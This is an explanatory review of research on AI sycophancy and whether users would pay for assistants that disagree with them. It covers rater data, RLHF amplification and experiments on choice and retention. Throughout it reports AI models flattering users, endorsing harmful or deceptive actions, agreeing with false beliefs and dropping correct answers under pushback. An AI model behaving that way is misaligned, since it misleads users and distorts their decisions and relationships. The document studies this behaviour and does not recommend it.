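# Would users pay more for AI assistants that disagree with them?

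## What a disagreeing assistant is, and what counts as paying more

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer questions, give advice and carry out tasks in conversation. They tend to agree with users and praise them more than the facts warrant, which researchers call sycophancy. The problem drew public attention in April 2025, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made the flattery obvious. Many people like agreeable answers, so it is unclear whether a company could attract users, keep them and charge them more by offering an assistant that tells them when they are wrong.

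Suppose a baker wants to leave a salaried job and deliver bread by subscription. Subscribers would pay $25 a month for one delivery a week. Each delivery would cost $4 in ingredients and packaging and $5 in driving, so four deliveries would cost $36 and the business would lose $11 a month on every subscriber. The baker, who has not added this up, expects 2,000 subscribers in the first year and asks an assistant whether the plan is ready to take to a bank.

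A *sycophantic* assistant replies that the plan is excellent, that subscriptions bring steady income and that any bank will notice the baker's passion. A *neutral* assistant sets out several perspectives, such as the appeal of steady income and the competition from supermarkets, but gives no verdict. A *challenging* assistant questions the plan, asking whether customers will tire of the same loaf and what happens when the van breaks down. A *candid* assistant points to the $11 loss and advises against going to the bank at that price.

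The challenging and the candid reply both disagree with the baker here. If the baker raises the price to $45, the loss becomes a margin of $9. The candid assistant then agrees that the sums work, but the challenging assistant still objects because its developers instructed it to.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of an AI assistant for experiments on personal advice. They gave all three the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, so the versions differed only in how they responded to the user's views. None of the three is candid in the sense used here, because the instructions fixed each version's stance regardless of the merits of the user's view. A finding that people dislike the challenging version is therefore only indirect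 evidence of how they would react to a candid one.

### Substance and tone

The sycophantic reply to the baker moves the verdict toward what the baker hopes to hear and adds praise. Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo, researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, treat these as two separate behaviours. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes their project as distinguishing *numerical* sycophancy, which departs from objective fact to bring an answer closer to the user's belief, from *verbal* sycophancy, the flattery and reassurance that make an answer pleasant whether or not it is right. If the assistant's own estimate is 300 subscribers but it answers 1,200 because the baker mentioned 2,000, that is numerical sycophancy. Telling the baker that the question shows real business sense is verbal sycophancy, even if the figure that follows is accurate. In an ongoing experiment, Raux and Zuo are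 varying both kinds of sycophancy in an assistant's answers to see how they affect people's decisions.

Much advice contains no number, so the broader terms *agreement in substance* and *flattery in tone* are more useful here. An assistant can also favor the user's view in substance without saying anything false, by choosing which arguments to raise. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 participants make decisions across 30 tasks, many of them after a chat with an AI model. The ordinary version of the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's initial leaning than one that opposed it. Conlon and Schwardmann scored flattery separately, and the chatbot was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks.

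Ordinary assistants thus tend to do both at once, but they need not. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, a survey of the field by Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), covers two experiments that separate them. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that agreement and praise have separable representations inside a language model, and that engineers can increase or reduce either without changing the other. Rathje and colleagues found that validating language mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. A company could therefore try to sell an assistant that is candid in substance and warm in tone. It could compliment the bread and then report the $11 loss. If buyers turned down an assistant that was both candid and cold, their refusal alone wouldn't show whether the candor or the coldness had put them off.

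*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead divides sycophancy into informational, cognitive and affective kinds, according to whether the assistant validates a user's facts, evaluations or feelings. Researchers also disagree about which behaviours are sycophantic. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from highly non-sycophantic to highly sycophantic. Although 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, their ratings matched poorly, with a single-rater reliability of 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Dropping a correct answer after the user pushes back was rated most sycophantic. Unwarranted praise also scored high, while deference that shows only in tone scored close to neutral.

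SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covered, but ELEPHANT, which measures validation and framing in personal advice, ranked Gemini as the least. A buyer therefore learns little from an announcement that an assistant has become "less sycophantic" unless the company names the behaviour it changed.

### When disagreement is worth money

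Whether a disagreement helps depends on whether the user was right in the first place.

| | The assistant agrees | The assistant disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| **The user is correct** | Confirmation. Useful if the user was in doubt and the assistant does not agree with everyone. | False alarm. The user loses time, or gives up a good plan. |
| **The user is wrong** | Missed error. The user goes ahead with a bad plan, perhaps more confidently. | Correction. The user can avoid the loss. |

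Sycophancy in substance belongs in the lower left cell, where the assistant agrees with a user who is wrong, although an assistant can also do this out of ignorance. Agreeing with a user who has the facts right is not a fault, and Ye and colleagues class it as non-sycophantic. The phrase "disagrees with me" covers both cells on the right, but only the lower one, where the user is wrong, is worth paying for.

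A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that the user's plan is wrong, *L* the loss from carrying out a wrong plan, and *C* the cost of giving up a good one. Let *h* be the share of wrong plans to which the assistant objects, and *f* the share of good plans to which it objects. If the user follows every objection, the assistant's advice is worth, on average,

*V* = *p* · *h* · *L* − (1 − *p*) · *f* · *C*

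compared with going ahead unaided. Suppose that 30% of plans are wrong, that a wrong plan costs $1,000 and that abandoning a good one costs $500. A challenging assistant that objects to everything has *h* = *f* = 1, and its advice is worth $300 − $350, a loss of $50 per plan. A candid assistant that catches 80% of the wrong plans and objects to 10% of the good ones is worth $240 − $35, or $205. A fully sycophantic assistant never objects, so its advice is worth nothing. These figures are invented, but the ordering does not depend on them very delicately: disagreement pays when it is accurate and when mistakes are expensive.

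Real users do not follow every objection. A user who checks each objection first avoids most of the harm from false alarms, which makes a challenging assistant look better. But the assistant then helps only if it raises the real flaw. If it asks only about stale loaves and broken vans, the baker could find good answers and still lose $11 on every subscriber.

A buyer of candour would also be paying for agreement that is informative. With the same figures, the chance that a plan is wrong falls from 30% to about 9% once the candid assistant approves it, but stays at 30% if the assistant approves everything.

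### Four measures of demand

At the end of the conversation, the baker might give a thumbs-up, a score, or a vote for one of two answers shown side by side. This is a *preference rating*. It costs nothing to give, and people usually give it before anyone knows which cell of the table the answer belongs in. Ratings matter because developers train models on them. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of the experts agreed that training on human preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy, and 74.5% agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses. The second figure measures what experts believe about users, not what users would pay for.

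*Choice* means picking one assistant over others. In one experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people held short conversations with the three unlabelled versions and then chose the one they most wanted to continue with. People's choices can differ from their ratings because choosing makes them compare the assistants and think about the next use. The baker may give the sycophantic reply five stars and the candid reply four, and still go back to the candid assistant before signing a lease. How pleasant a conversation is can also differ from how useful it is, so Conlon and Schwardmann asked about each separately. They then measured how willing participants were to use the same chatbot for a later decision, giving them an incentive to answer truthfully.

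*Retention*, the share of users who are still using or paying for a product after a given time, can reflect how advice turned out, which a choice made after ten minutes cannot. Companies study it with A/B tests, in which they randomly give users one of two versions of a product and compare what the two groups do. Retention should favour the candid assistant when users can see the results of bad advice, as a baker eventually will in the accounts. But a baker who drops a plan after a warning never sees the loss it prevented, and one who goes ahead and fails may blame the supermarket. Someone who asks about a quarrel with a sister may never learn whether the advice was right. Retention also depends on things unrelated to candour, such as habit, a long stored history, or an employer who has already bought the licence.

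The last measure is *willingness to pay*, the highest price at which a person would still take the product. The *premium* is the difference between what the person would pay for two versions that differ in only one feature. If the baker would pay up to $20 a month for an ordinary assistant and up to $26 for a candid one, the premium for candour is $6. The premium is negative if the baker would pay less for the candid one. People who use an assistant more won't necessarily pay more for it. One person may open an assistant every day and refuse to pay anything, while another consults it twice a year about contracts and would pay a great deal.

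Existing prices reveal little about this premium. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users*, ChatGPT's consumer plans cost $8, $20 and $200 a month in January 2026. Someone who buys the $20 plan values the whole bundle at $20 or more, but the plans differ in things like usage limits and advertising, and none offers disagreement as a feature. Buyers would also have to notice that an assistant disagrees more before they would pay extra for it. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found no study that explicitly measured how people perceive it. Ibrahim and colleagues have since come close by asking participants how much their assistant had validated and challenged them.

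### How assistants earn money

Which of the four measures a company watches depends on who pays it. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists its sources of income as advertising, consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, and access for developers who pay by usage. The company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). About half came from businesses and half from consumers, according to 孙's *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (2026), a Chinese-language report based on an interview with the company's finance chief. Nearly 100 million people paid for ChatGPT, roughly 8.5% of its weekly users. The rest use it free, and OpenAI has shown advertisements to some of them since February 2026. The first test included only adults in the United States on the free plan or the cheapest paid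 plan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By early December, advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

Anthropic, which makes Claude, sells no advertising. Its income comes from metered usage and subscriptions (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, a Chinese analysis of the same filing, puts metered usage at about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Subscriptions for businesses and individuals made up the other 20%. Anthropic books the cost of free use under sales and marketing. It leaves out individual subscribers when it reports to investors how much its existing customers' spending has grown.

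Advertising gives a company a reason to care about retention (how often users come back) even when those users pay nothing, though PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* quotes OpenAI's pledge that it "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". Subscriptions depend on renewal by the same person who hears the disagreement. Under a business contract, the payer and the user are often different people, and an employer may want an assistant that corrects staff even if the staff would rate it lower for doing so. OpenAI may be shifting its attention toward those who pay. In early December 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, told employees that the company's main measure would now be "time-discounted revenue" instead of the number of people using ChatGPT, according to *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (Neely, 2026), which relays a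 Bloomberg report. The free and cheap plans will stay, but Brockman wrote that OpenAI will sometimes build first for customers who can pay.

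## Which answers people rate highly

Ratings matter even to a company that cares only about revenue, because they affect how an assistant behaves before anyone subscribes to it. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training can teach the assistant to agree, and customers who would have paid for a more candid one may never get to try it.

### From a rating to a trained assistant

An assistant begins as a language model trained on a very large amount of text. Its developer then collects people's judgments of its answers. Usually, the model writes two answers to the same request and a person, who may be a paid crowd-worker or an ordinary user, picks the better one. Developers can also use ratings from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in their products, as OpenAI did for the update it withdrew in April 2025.

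Human judgments are slow and expensive, so the developer uses them to train a second model, the *preference model*, to predict which answers people would pick. It gives every answer a score. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the standard formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

The assistant then writes many new answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the assistant's behavior drifts from where it started. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

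A slight preference among raters can become a strong one in the assistant. Suppose the baker's question gets two equally clear and detailed replies, one approving the plan and one objecting to it, and raters choose the approving one 56% of the time. The preference model turns this into a fixed score difference of 0.24, so it ranks the approving reply first every time, even though raters often chose the objection. If half of the assistant's drafts approve the plan and the developer keeps the higher-scoring of two drafts, the one it keeps will approve 75% of the time. With four drafts, this rises to 94%.

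In reinforcement learning, the result depends on the weight of the penalty, β. Under the usual form of penalty, full training multiplies the assistant's odds of approving by exp(0.24/β). With β = 1, an assistant that approved half the time ends up approving 56% of the time, which is also how often raters prefer the approving draft. With β = 0.1, it approves 92% of the time. These figures are invented and assume that the drafts differ only in whether they approve. If the drafts also differ in accuracy, and raters reward accuracy more than agreement, many of the top-scoring drafts will be accurate objections.

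*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally explains this amplification and proposes a change to training that blocks any increase in agreement with the user's stance, while keeping the assistant as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce.

### Early evidence that raters reward agreement

The 56% in the example reflects roughly the largest effect that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found for any single feature of an answer in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a set of crowd-workers' choices that Anthropic had collected. They then estimated how much each feature raised the chance that people preferred an answer. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness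 also raised the chance, but no feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points.

The same researchers also compared agreeing answers with correct ones, using prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions and asks for a comment. To make the agreeing answers convincing, they generated 4,096 drafts for each misconception and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

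The crowd-workers were judging answers to somebody else's misconception, so they had no belief of their own to defend, and they could not look anything up. When they chose the wrong answer, it was probably because good writing had persuaded them. Their choices are therefore weak evidence that users like being agreed with, although people often cite them for that.

Using the preference model to improve answers had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 drafts, the assistant agreed less often with wrong answers that users suggested and repeated fewer of their mistakes. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the assistant increasingly repeated users' mistakes and tailored its feedback to what they liked. The assistant was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings cannot be the only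 cause.

### Do raters favour agreement when the user is wrong?

An answer that matches the user's belief may be right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. The researchers, at Meta, used an AI grader to judge whether each user claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The grader matched human labels on about 92% of test items. They applied it to three sets of human choices and computed a gap, which is how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

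| Dataset | Who judged the answers | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers choosing as if the request were their own | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open site for comparing models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

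*Gaps in percentage points, from Bhattacharjee and colleagues.*

The overall gaps are small, and in all three datasets the most common outcome was that both answers agreed with the user equally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement. In HH-RLHF, the dataset analysed in the 2023 paper, the preference for agreement is much weaker on invalid moral claims than on valid facts.

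The Chatbot Arena row deserves more weight than its modest overall gap suggests, because its voters are real users choosing the answer they prefer, which makes them the closest of the three groups to paying customers. When they had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points. The gap also rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, whereas in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The two answers in an Arena vote usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may also have been better written. Even so, the Arena figures give little support to the idea that people stop rewarding agreement when the stakes are high.

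Ratings also depend on the raters' instructions and role. Annotators in Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when the user's moral claim was invalid. A developer could therefore get a less sycophantic training signal by changing who rates the answers and what instructions they receive.

Developers also use AI models to judge answers, which can introduce other biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that made an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small model using grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, unwarranted agreement was 2.95 points higher with emphasis than with suppression. Randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

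### Being told you were in the wrong

Cheng, Lee and colleagues used random assignment to find out how the same person would have rated the opposite verdict, which old votes cannot show (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026).

The researchers first measured sycophancy in 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in another set, all of which were harmful, deceptive or otherwise problematic.

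Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 804 and 801 people imagined they had written one such post and read a randomly assigned reply that either affirmed their conduct or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with an assistant that was randomly assigned to take their side or not.

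Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. Their trust in the assistant's competence was 6 to 8% higher, and their trust in its integrity was 6 to 9% higher. They also said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions, but they stated that intention after a single encounter, so it is weak evidence of how many would have come back a month later.

In one of the two imagined-conflict experiments, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies, making some warm and informal and others neutral and machine-like. Agreement in substance raised the ratings, but tone had no significant effect on rated quality or on the intention to return. In the other experiment, they told some participants that a person had written the reply. This raised the ratings overall, but participants still preferred the affirming version.

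The agreement people rated highly also changed what they intended to do. In the live conversations, participants who got agreement felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They don't seem to have noticed the slant, since they described the sycophantic and disapproving assistants as objective equally often, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*.

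The imagined conflicts test reactions to candour better than the live conversations do. In the imagined conflicts, the critical reply matched the community's verdict, so it resembles a correction from a candid assistant, and people still rated it lower. For the live conversations, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in their preprint that they instructed the disapproving assistant to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". It did so whatever the user had done, so some of its objections must have been unwarranted. There was no neutral version, because readers often took neutral replies as approval. The live experiment therefore compares approval with condemnation, which probably exaggerates what a company would lose by offering a candid assistant. Even so, the difference in rated quality was a modest 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, which implies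 that the condemning assistant still scored about 5 out of 7.

### An assistant told to judge claims on their merits

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came closer to testing a candid assistant. They tested four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to judge the user's claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. Two others were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no special instructions.

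The instructions greatly affected accuracy when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. On general-knowledge questions without such pressure, all four versions did about equally well.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions with one of the versions. On five-point scales, the objective assistant scored 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The trust result is the most awkward for anyone hoping to sell a candid assistant, since they would presumably advertise it as trustworthy.

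But the participants had no way to see what the objective assistant was good at, because they were discussing topics with no correct answer: a four-day working week, content moderation on social media and a ban on single-use plastics. They could notice that it made them doubt their views. Their confidence in their own opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one. In a separate study, 198 people used the assistants for feedback on emails they had written. The objective version's feedback did not detectably improve the final emails more than the other versions' feedback did, so these users also had little extra benefit to reward. Naveed and Fain also did not vary tone independently of agreement, so their objective assistant may have lost points for sounding curt, even though it was instructed to be respectful.

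Neither sycophantic version got significantly higher ratings than the ordinary assistant, which already agreed with users' stated views between 72% and 80% of the time on standard tests. Conlon and Schwardmann also found, in their decision tasks, that making the chatbot more sycophantic than usual did not make people rate it as more useful or enjoyable. They note that one would expect this if companies had already tuned their models to the level of sycophancy that users like. In that case, a developer that follows ratings would have little reason to add more sycophancy, but its ratings would fall if it removed much of what is already there.

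### GPT-4o against GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI changed the level of flattery in ChatGPT when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Some users complained that the new model was stiff and robotic. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, funded and ran a blind comparison of the two models. It had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations on topics such as life advice, venting and casual chat. Both models answered each prompt under random labels.

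Across 850 conversations, evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties. They flagged sycophancy as a problem 9% of the time for GPT-4o and 2% for GPT-5. The preference margin is thin, although Surge AI describes it as a clear preference for GPT-4o. If evaluators had no real preference, a gap at least this wide would still occur about one time in eight, even if all the conversations were independent.

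The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of flattery, because the models differed in many other ways. Evaluators found GPT-4o more human in its phrasing and GPT-5 better at follow-up questions. Some preferred GPT-5 because it gave them something to work on instead of reassurance. One had asked about a lack of success in dating and wanted practical advice, which was hard to find among GPT-4o's emotional reassurances. Surge sells this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in showing that personality matters and that human raters can detect it. Still, its result suggests that a model can become much less visibly sycophantic without losing many votes, even in conversations where people often want comfort.

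### Ratings before and after people act

Unlike paid evaluators, users have to live with the advice they get. The largest body of evidence about them comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of Claude conversations led by the first author of the 2023 paper. The study looks for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that they are being persecuted, call their partner toxic, or write a complete message for them to send to an ex. Disempowerment potential is broader than sycophancy, but Anthropic says that sycophantic validation is the most common way conversations risk distorting users' beliefs.

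The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average.

The share of thumbs-up fell well below average when the text suggested that users had acted on Claude's value judgments or sent the messages it drafted. Some wrote that they immediately regretted sending a message, or that it had not sounded like them. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still rated their conversations above average.

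The two sets of ratings come from different conversations, so they don't show that people lower their rating of the same advice once they see the results. The classifier often identified users who had acted by the regret they expressed, so it partly selected for low ratings. Users who acted and were pleased, or who never mentioned it, are harder to detect. Anthropic adds that people who leave feedback may not resemble other users. The exception for false beliefs is perhaps more informative, because it fits the simple explanation that people who never find out an answer was wrong have no reason to mark it down.

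Anthropic's training does not seem to directly reward the disempowering answers that users appear to like. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such answers and sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then selected the answers that scored highest on a preference model trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much, so the preference model did little to encourage or discourage them.

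### A taste for agreement or a mistake about who is right

Nearly all of these ratings come from people who did not know whether the answer was right. Those who rated a wrong but agreeable answer highly may have enjoyed the agreement itself, or they may have believed the answer because it matched what they already thought. The baker who expects 2,000 subscribers, for example, will find an estimate of 1,200 more credible than one of 300.

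People may also check the two estimates differently. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers a user who accepts expected answers at face value and checks surprising ones more closely. Such a user would catch errors in answers that disagree with them but miss errors in answers that agree. In the paper's model, even if the user checks every answer equally often, it is still optimal for the assistant to exaggerate toward what the user hopes to hear, though by less.

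If people rate agreeable answers highly because they mistake them for accurate ones, a company selling candour can correct the mistake by showing customers how often its assistant turned out to be right. But if people like agreement for its own sake, they would still prefer it after seeing that record, and would want a discount for putting up with disagreement.

*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026) describes a registered experiment that could tell them apart. The plan was to recruit 800 American adults and ask each of them 40 multiple-choice questions. After answering each of 30 of these questions, participants would see an AI answer, state how likely it was to be correct and rate it out of five stars. Some participants would get questions on English and mathematics, and others would get questions about American demographic groups on which political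 and social misperceptions are common. All would have an incentive to base their ratings on the kind of answers they want from an assistant.

The experiment randomly varies whether the AI is right and whether it agrees with the participant, so all four combinations occur. The AI agrees with 45% of wrong answers from half of the participants and 25% from the other half, while its overall accuracy stays about the same. Crucially, half of the participants learn the correct answer before they rate the AI, and the other half learn it only afterwards.

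This separates the explanations if we look only at the AI's wrong answers and compare the ratings of those that agreed with the participant with the ratings of those that did not. For example, people who don't yet know the truth might give the agreeing answers 4.0 stars and the others 2.5, a gap of 1.5. People who already know the truth can't mistake the agreeing answers for correct ones. If they give 1.8 and 1.5 stars, the remaining gap of 0.3 is a preference for agreement, and the other 1.2 came from the mistake. If the gap stayed at 1.5, all of it would be preference. The gap could even turn negative if people resent an assistant that went along with their error.

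Participants could reasonably rate a wrong answer lower when it disagrees with them, even if they don't like flattery. Such an answer might lead them to abandon a correct choice, whereas a wrong answer that agrees with them leaves their choice unchanged. Comparing only participants who were themselves wrong would reduce this problem, because they had no correct choice to abandon.

Caprini and colleagues scheduled the experiment for May 2026, and only its registered design is public. They also planned to measure what participants would pay for an AI that fits their own ratings. The smallest effect in a pilot mentioned in the registration was 0.62 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. The registration does not give the direction, so the pilot may have found that people still like agreement when they know it was wrong, or that they like the assistant less for it.

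## Which assistant people pick after trying several

Two experiments from 2026 measured which assistant people choose, with results that seem to conflict. In the first, most people wanted to keep talking to a sycophantic assistant. In the second, making a chatbot more sycophantic made people slightly less willing to use it again.

### Three assistants for a personal problem

In the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 American adults each discussed a personal situation with the unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, in random order and for three turns per assistant. Afterwards, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. The other two got 25.0% and 20.4%. These shares are calculated from the paper's test statistic, which isn't enough to tell which of the two smaller ones belongs to the challenging assistant. The gap between those two is only 23 people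 and could easily be due to chance. Either way, at least a fifth of participants chose to continue with the assistant that had questioned their views. Neither the topic nor which assistant people tried first had a detectable effect on their choice.

People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than those who chose the neutral or challenging one to say that their assistant understood them best. Compared with people who chose the challenging assistant, they more often said theirs was the easiest to talk to and less often said it gave the most objective advice.

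The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice. If the majority had picked the sycophantic assistant because they thought it gave better advice, they should have cited usefulness more often than the others did. They cited being understood instead, so they seem more likely to have a taste for agreement than to have mistaken agreeable answers for accurate ones. But people are not always good at explaining their own choices, and an adviser who seems to understand the situation may also seem more likely to be right about it.

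This preference would have been hard to predict from what people say they want. In a separate study by the same team, 228 people rated how important various kinds of support would be if they discussed a problem with an AI system or with someone close to them. They wanted practical advice and new perspectives about equally from both, but wanted care and validation much more from people. When another 391 people discussed a problem with the sycophantic or the neutral assistant, the two scored about the same on practical advice, but the sycophantic one scored higher on care, validation and confidence about what to do next. Customers might therefore tell a company in a survey that they want information from its assistant, but still choose an assistant that offers comfort.

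The way the researchers built the assistants may have widened the gap. All three ran on GPT-4o. For the neutral version, the model wrote a reply and a second pass removed any validating or affirming language. This may have also removed some warmth, even though the instructions on tone were identical. For the challenging version, the researchers inserted a hidden exchange in which the user appeared to ask the model to point out contradictions and flaws in their reasoning. Participants could not choose an ordinary assistant or a candid one.

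### Twelve conversations over three weeks

A first impression formed over three turns can wear off. In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues also randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three assistants or to a control group without one. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each, on topics such as relationships, careers and personal habits. They never tried the other versions, so the study measures how people respond to the assistant they have when they can't compare it directly with the others.

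The sycophantic assistant kept its advantage across the sessions. People who used it rated their conversations as more helpful than people who used the neutral or challenging assistant did. They also felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on its advice. Of the measures, only how understood people felt rose over the three weeks. It rose for the neutral assistant too, but faster for the sycophantic one, although neither assistant stored earlier conversations. These results show no sign that people tire of being agreed with within three weeks.

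These ratings are stronger evidence than the one-off choice that a candid assistant would be hard to sell, because of the topics. The researchers deliberately wrote prompts in which the user was considering, or had already done, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. An assistant that always objects will make fewer unwarranted objections in these cases than it would to a random sample of people's plans. The challenging assistant was therefore closer to a candid one here, and people still found it less helpful than the sycophantic one. However, they gave their ratings straight after each conversation, before ending a friendship or losing sleep could have had much effect.

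The study also found that users of the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, though they did not spend less time with others. They rated these interactions 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral assistant. Much of the difference was statistically linked to how the assistant compared with the people in their lives. Users of the neutral assistant felt better understood by people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic one.

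Their interest in using the assistant moved the other way. Each week, participants reported how inclined they were to take personal problems to their assistant and to close friends or family. They still preferred friends and family, but by 0.37 points less with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. A product can therefore become more attractive by making the alternatives look worse, and a company that tracks only its own ratings would see this as an improvement.

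Dropout is only weak evidence of whether people leave an assistant that challenges them. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, about 84% of participants who had an assistant completed all 12 sessions, and the share did not differ significantly among the three versions. But the researchers paid participants and added a $10 bonus for completing every session, so people had a good reason to stay with an assistant they disliked.

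### A more sycophantic chatbot for economic decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann asked each participant to make ten decisions, such as how to divide money between a savings account and an investment fund, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or what tax a person with a given income would owe. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after chatting for up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Every participant experienced all three conditions.

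The two chatbots had the same instructions, except that the more sycophantic one was also told to help participants feel confident about their leaning and their reasons for it. This addition raised the share of arguments that supported the participant's leaning from 62% for the ordinary chatbot to 77% for the more sycophantic one.

After each chat, participants rated its usefulness and enjoyment from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future conversation. The researchers acted on one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues only asked people which assistant they would want to continue with.

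| | Usefulness (1–5) | Enjoyment (1–5) | Wanted the same chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average over all chats** | 3.52 | 3.51 | 65% |
| **Effect of the more sycophantic instructions** | −0.07 | −0.03 | −1.5 points |
| **Effect of using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o** | +0.18 | +0.12 | +5.6 points |

*Results from Conlon and Schwardmann. Points are percentage points.*

The 1.5-point drop in demand is only marginally significant. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 3 points to essentially no change, so the experiment gives little reason to think that people dislike the extra sycophancy much. It gives fairly good evidence that they don't want a chatbot to support them even more than usual, since that would have raised demand, and any rise must have been tiny. The newer model was more popular by a much wider margin, so the model's general quality mattered more to these participants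 than the extra flattery.

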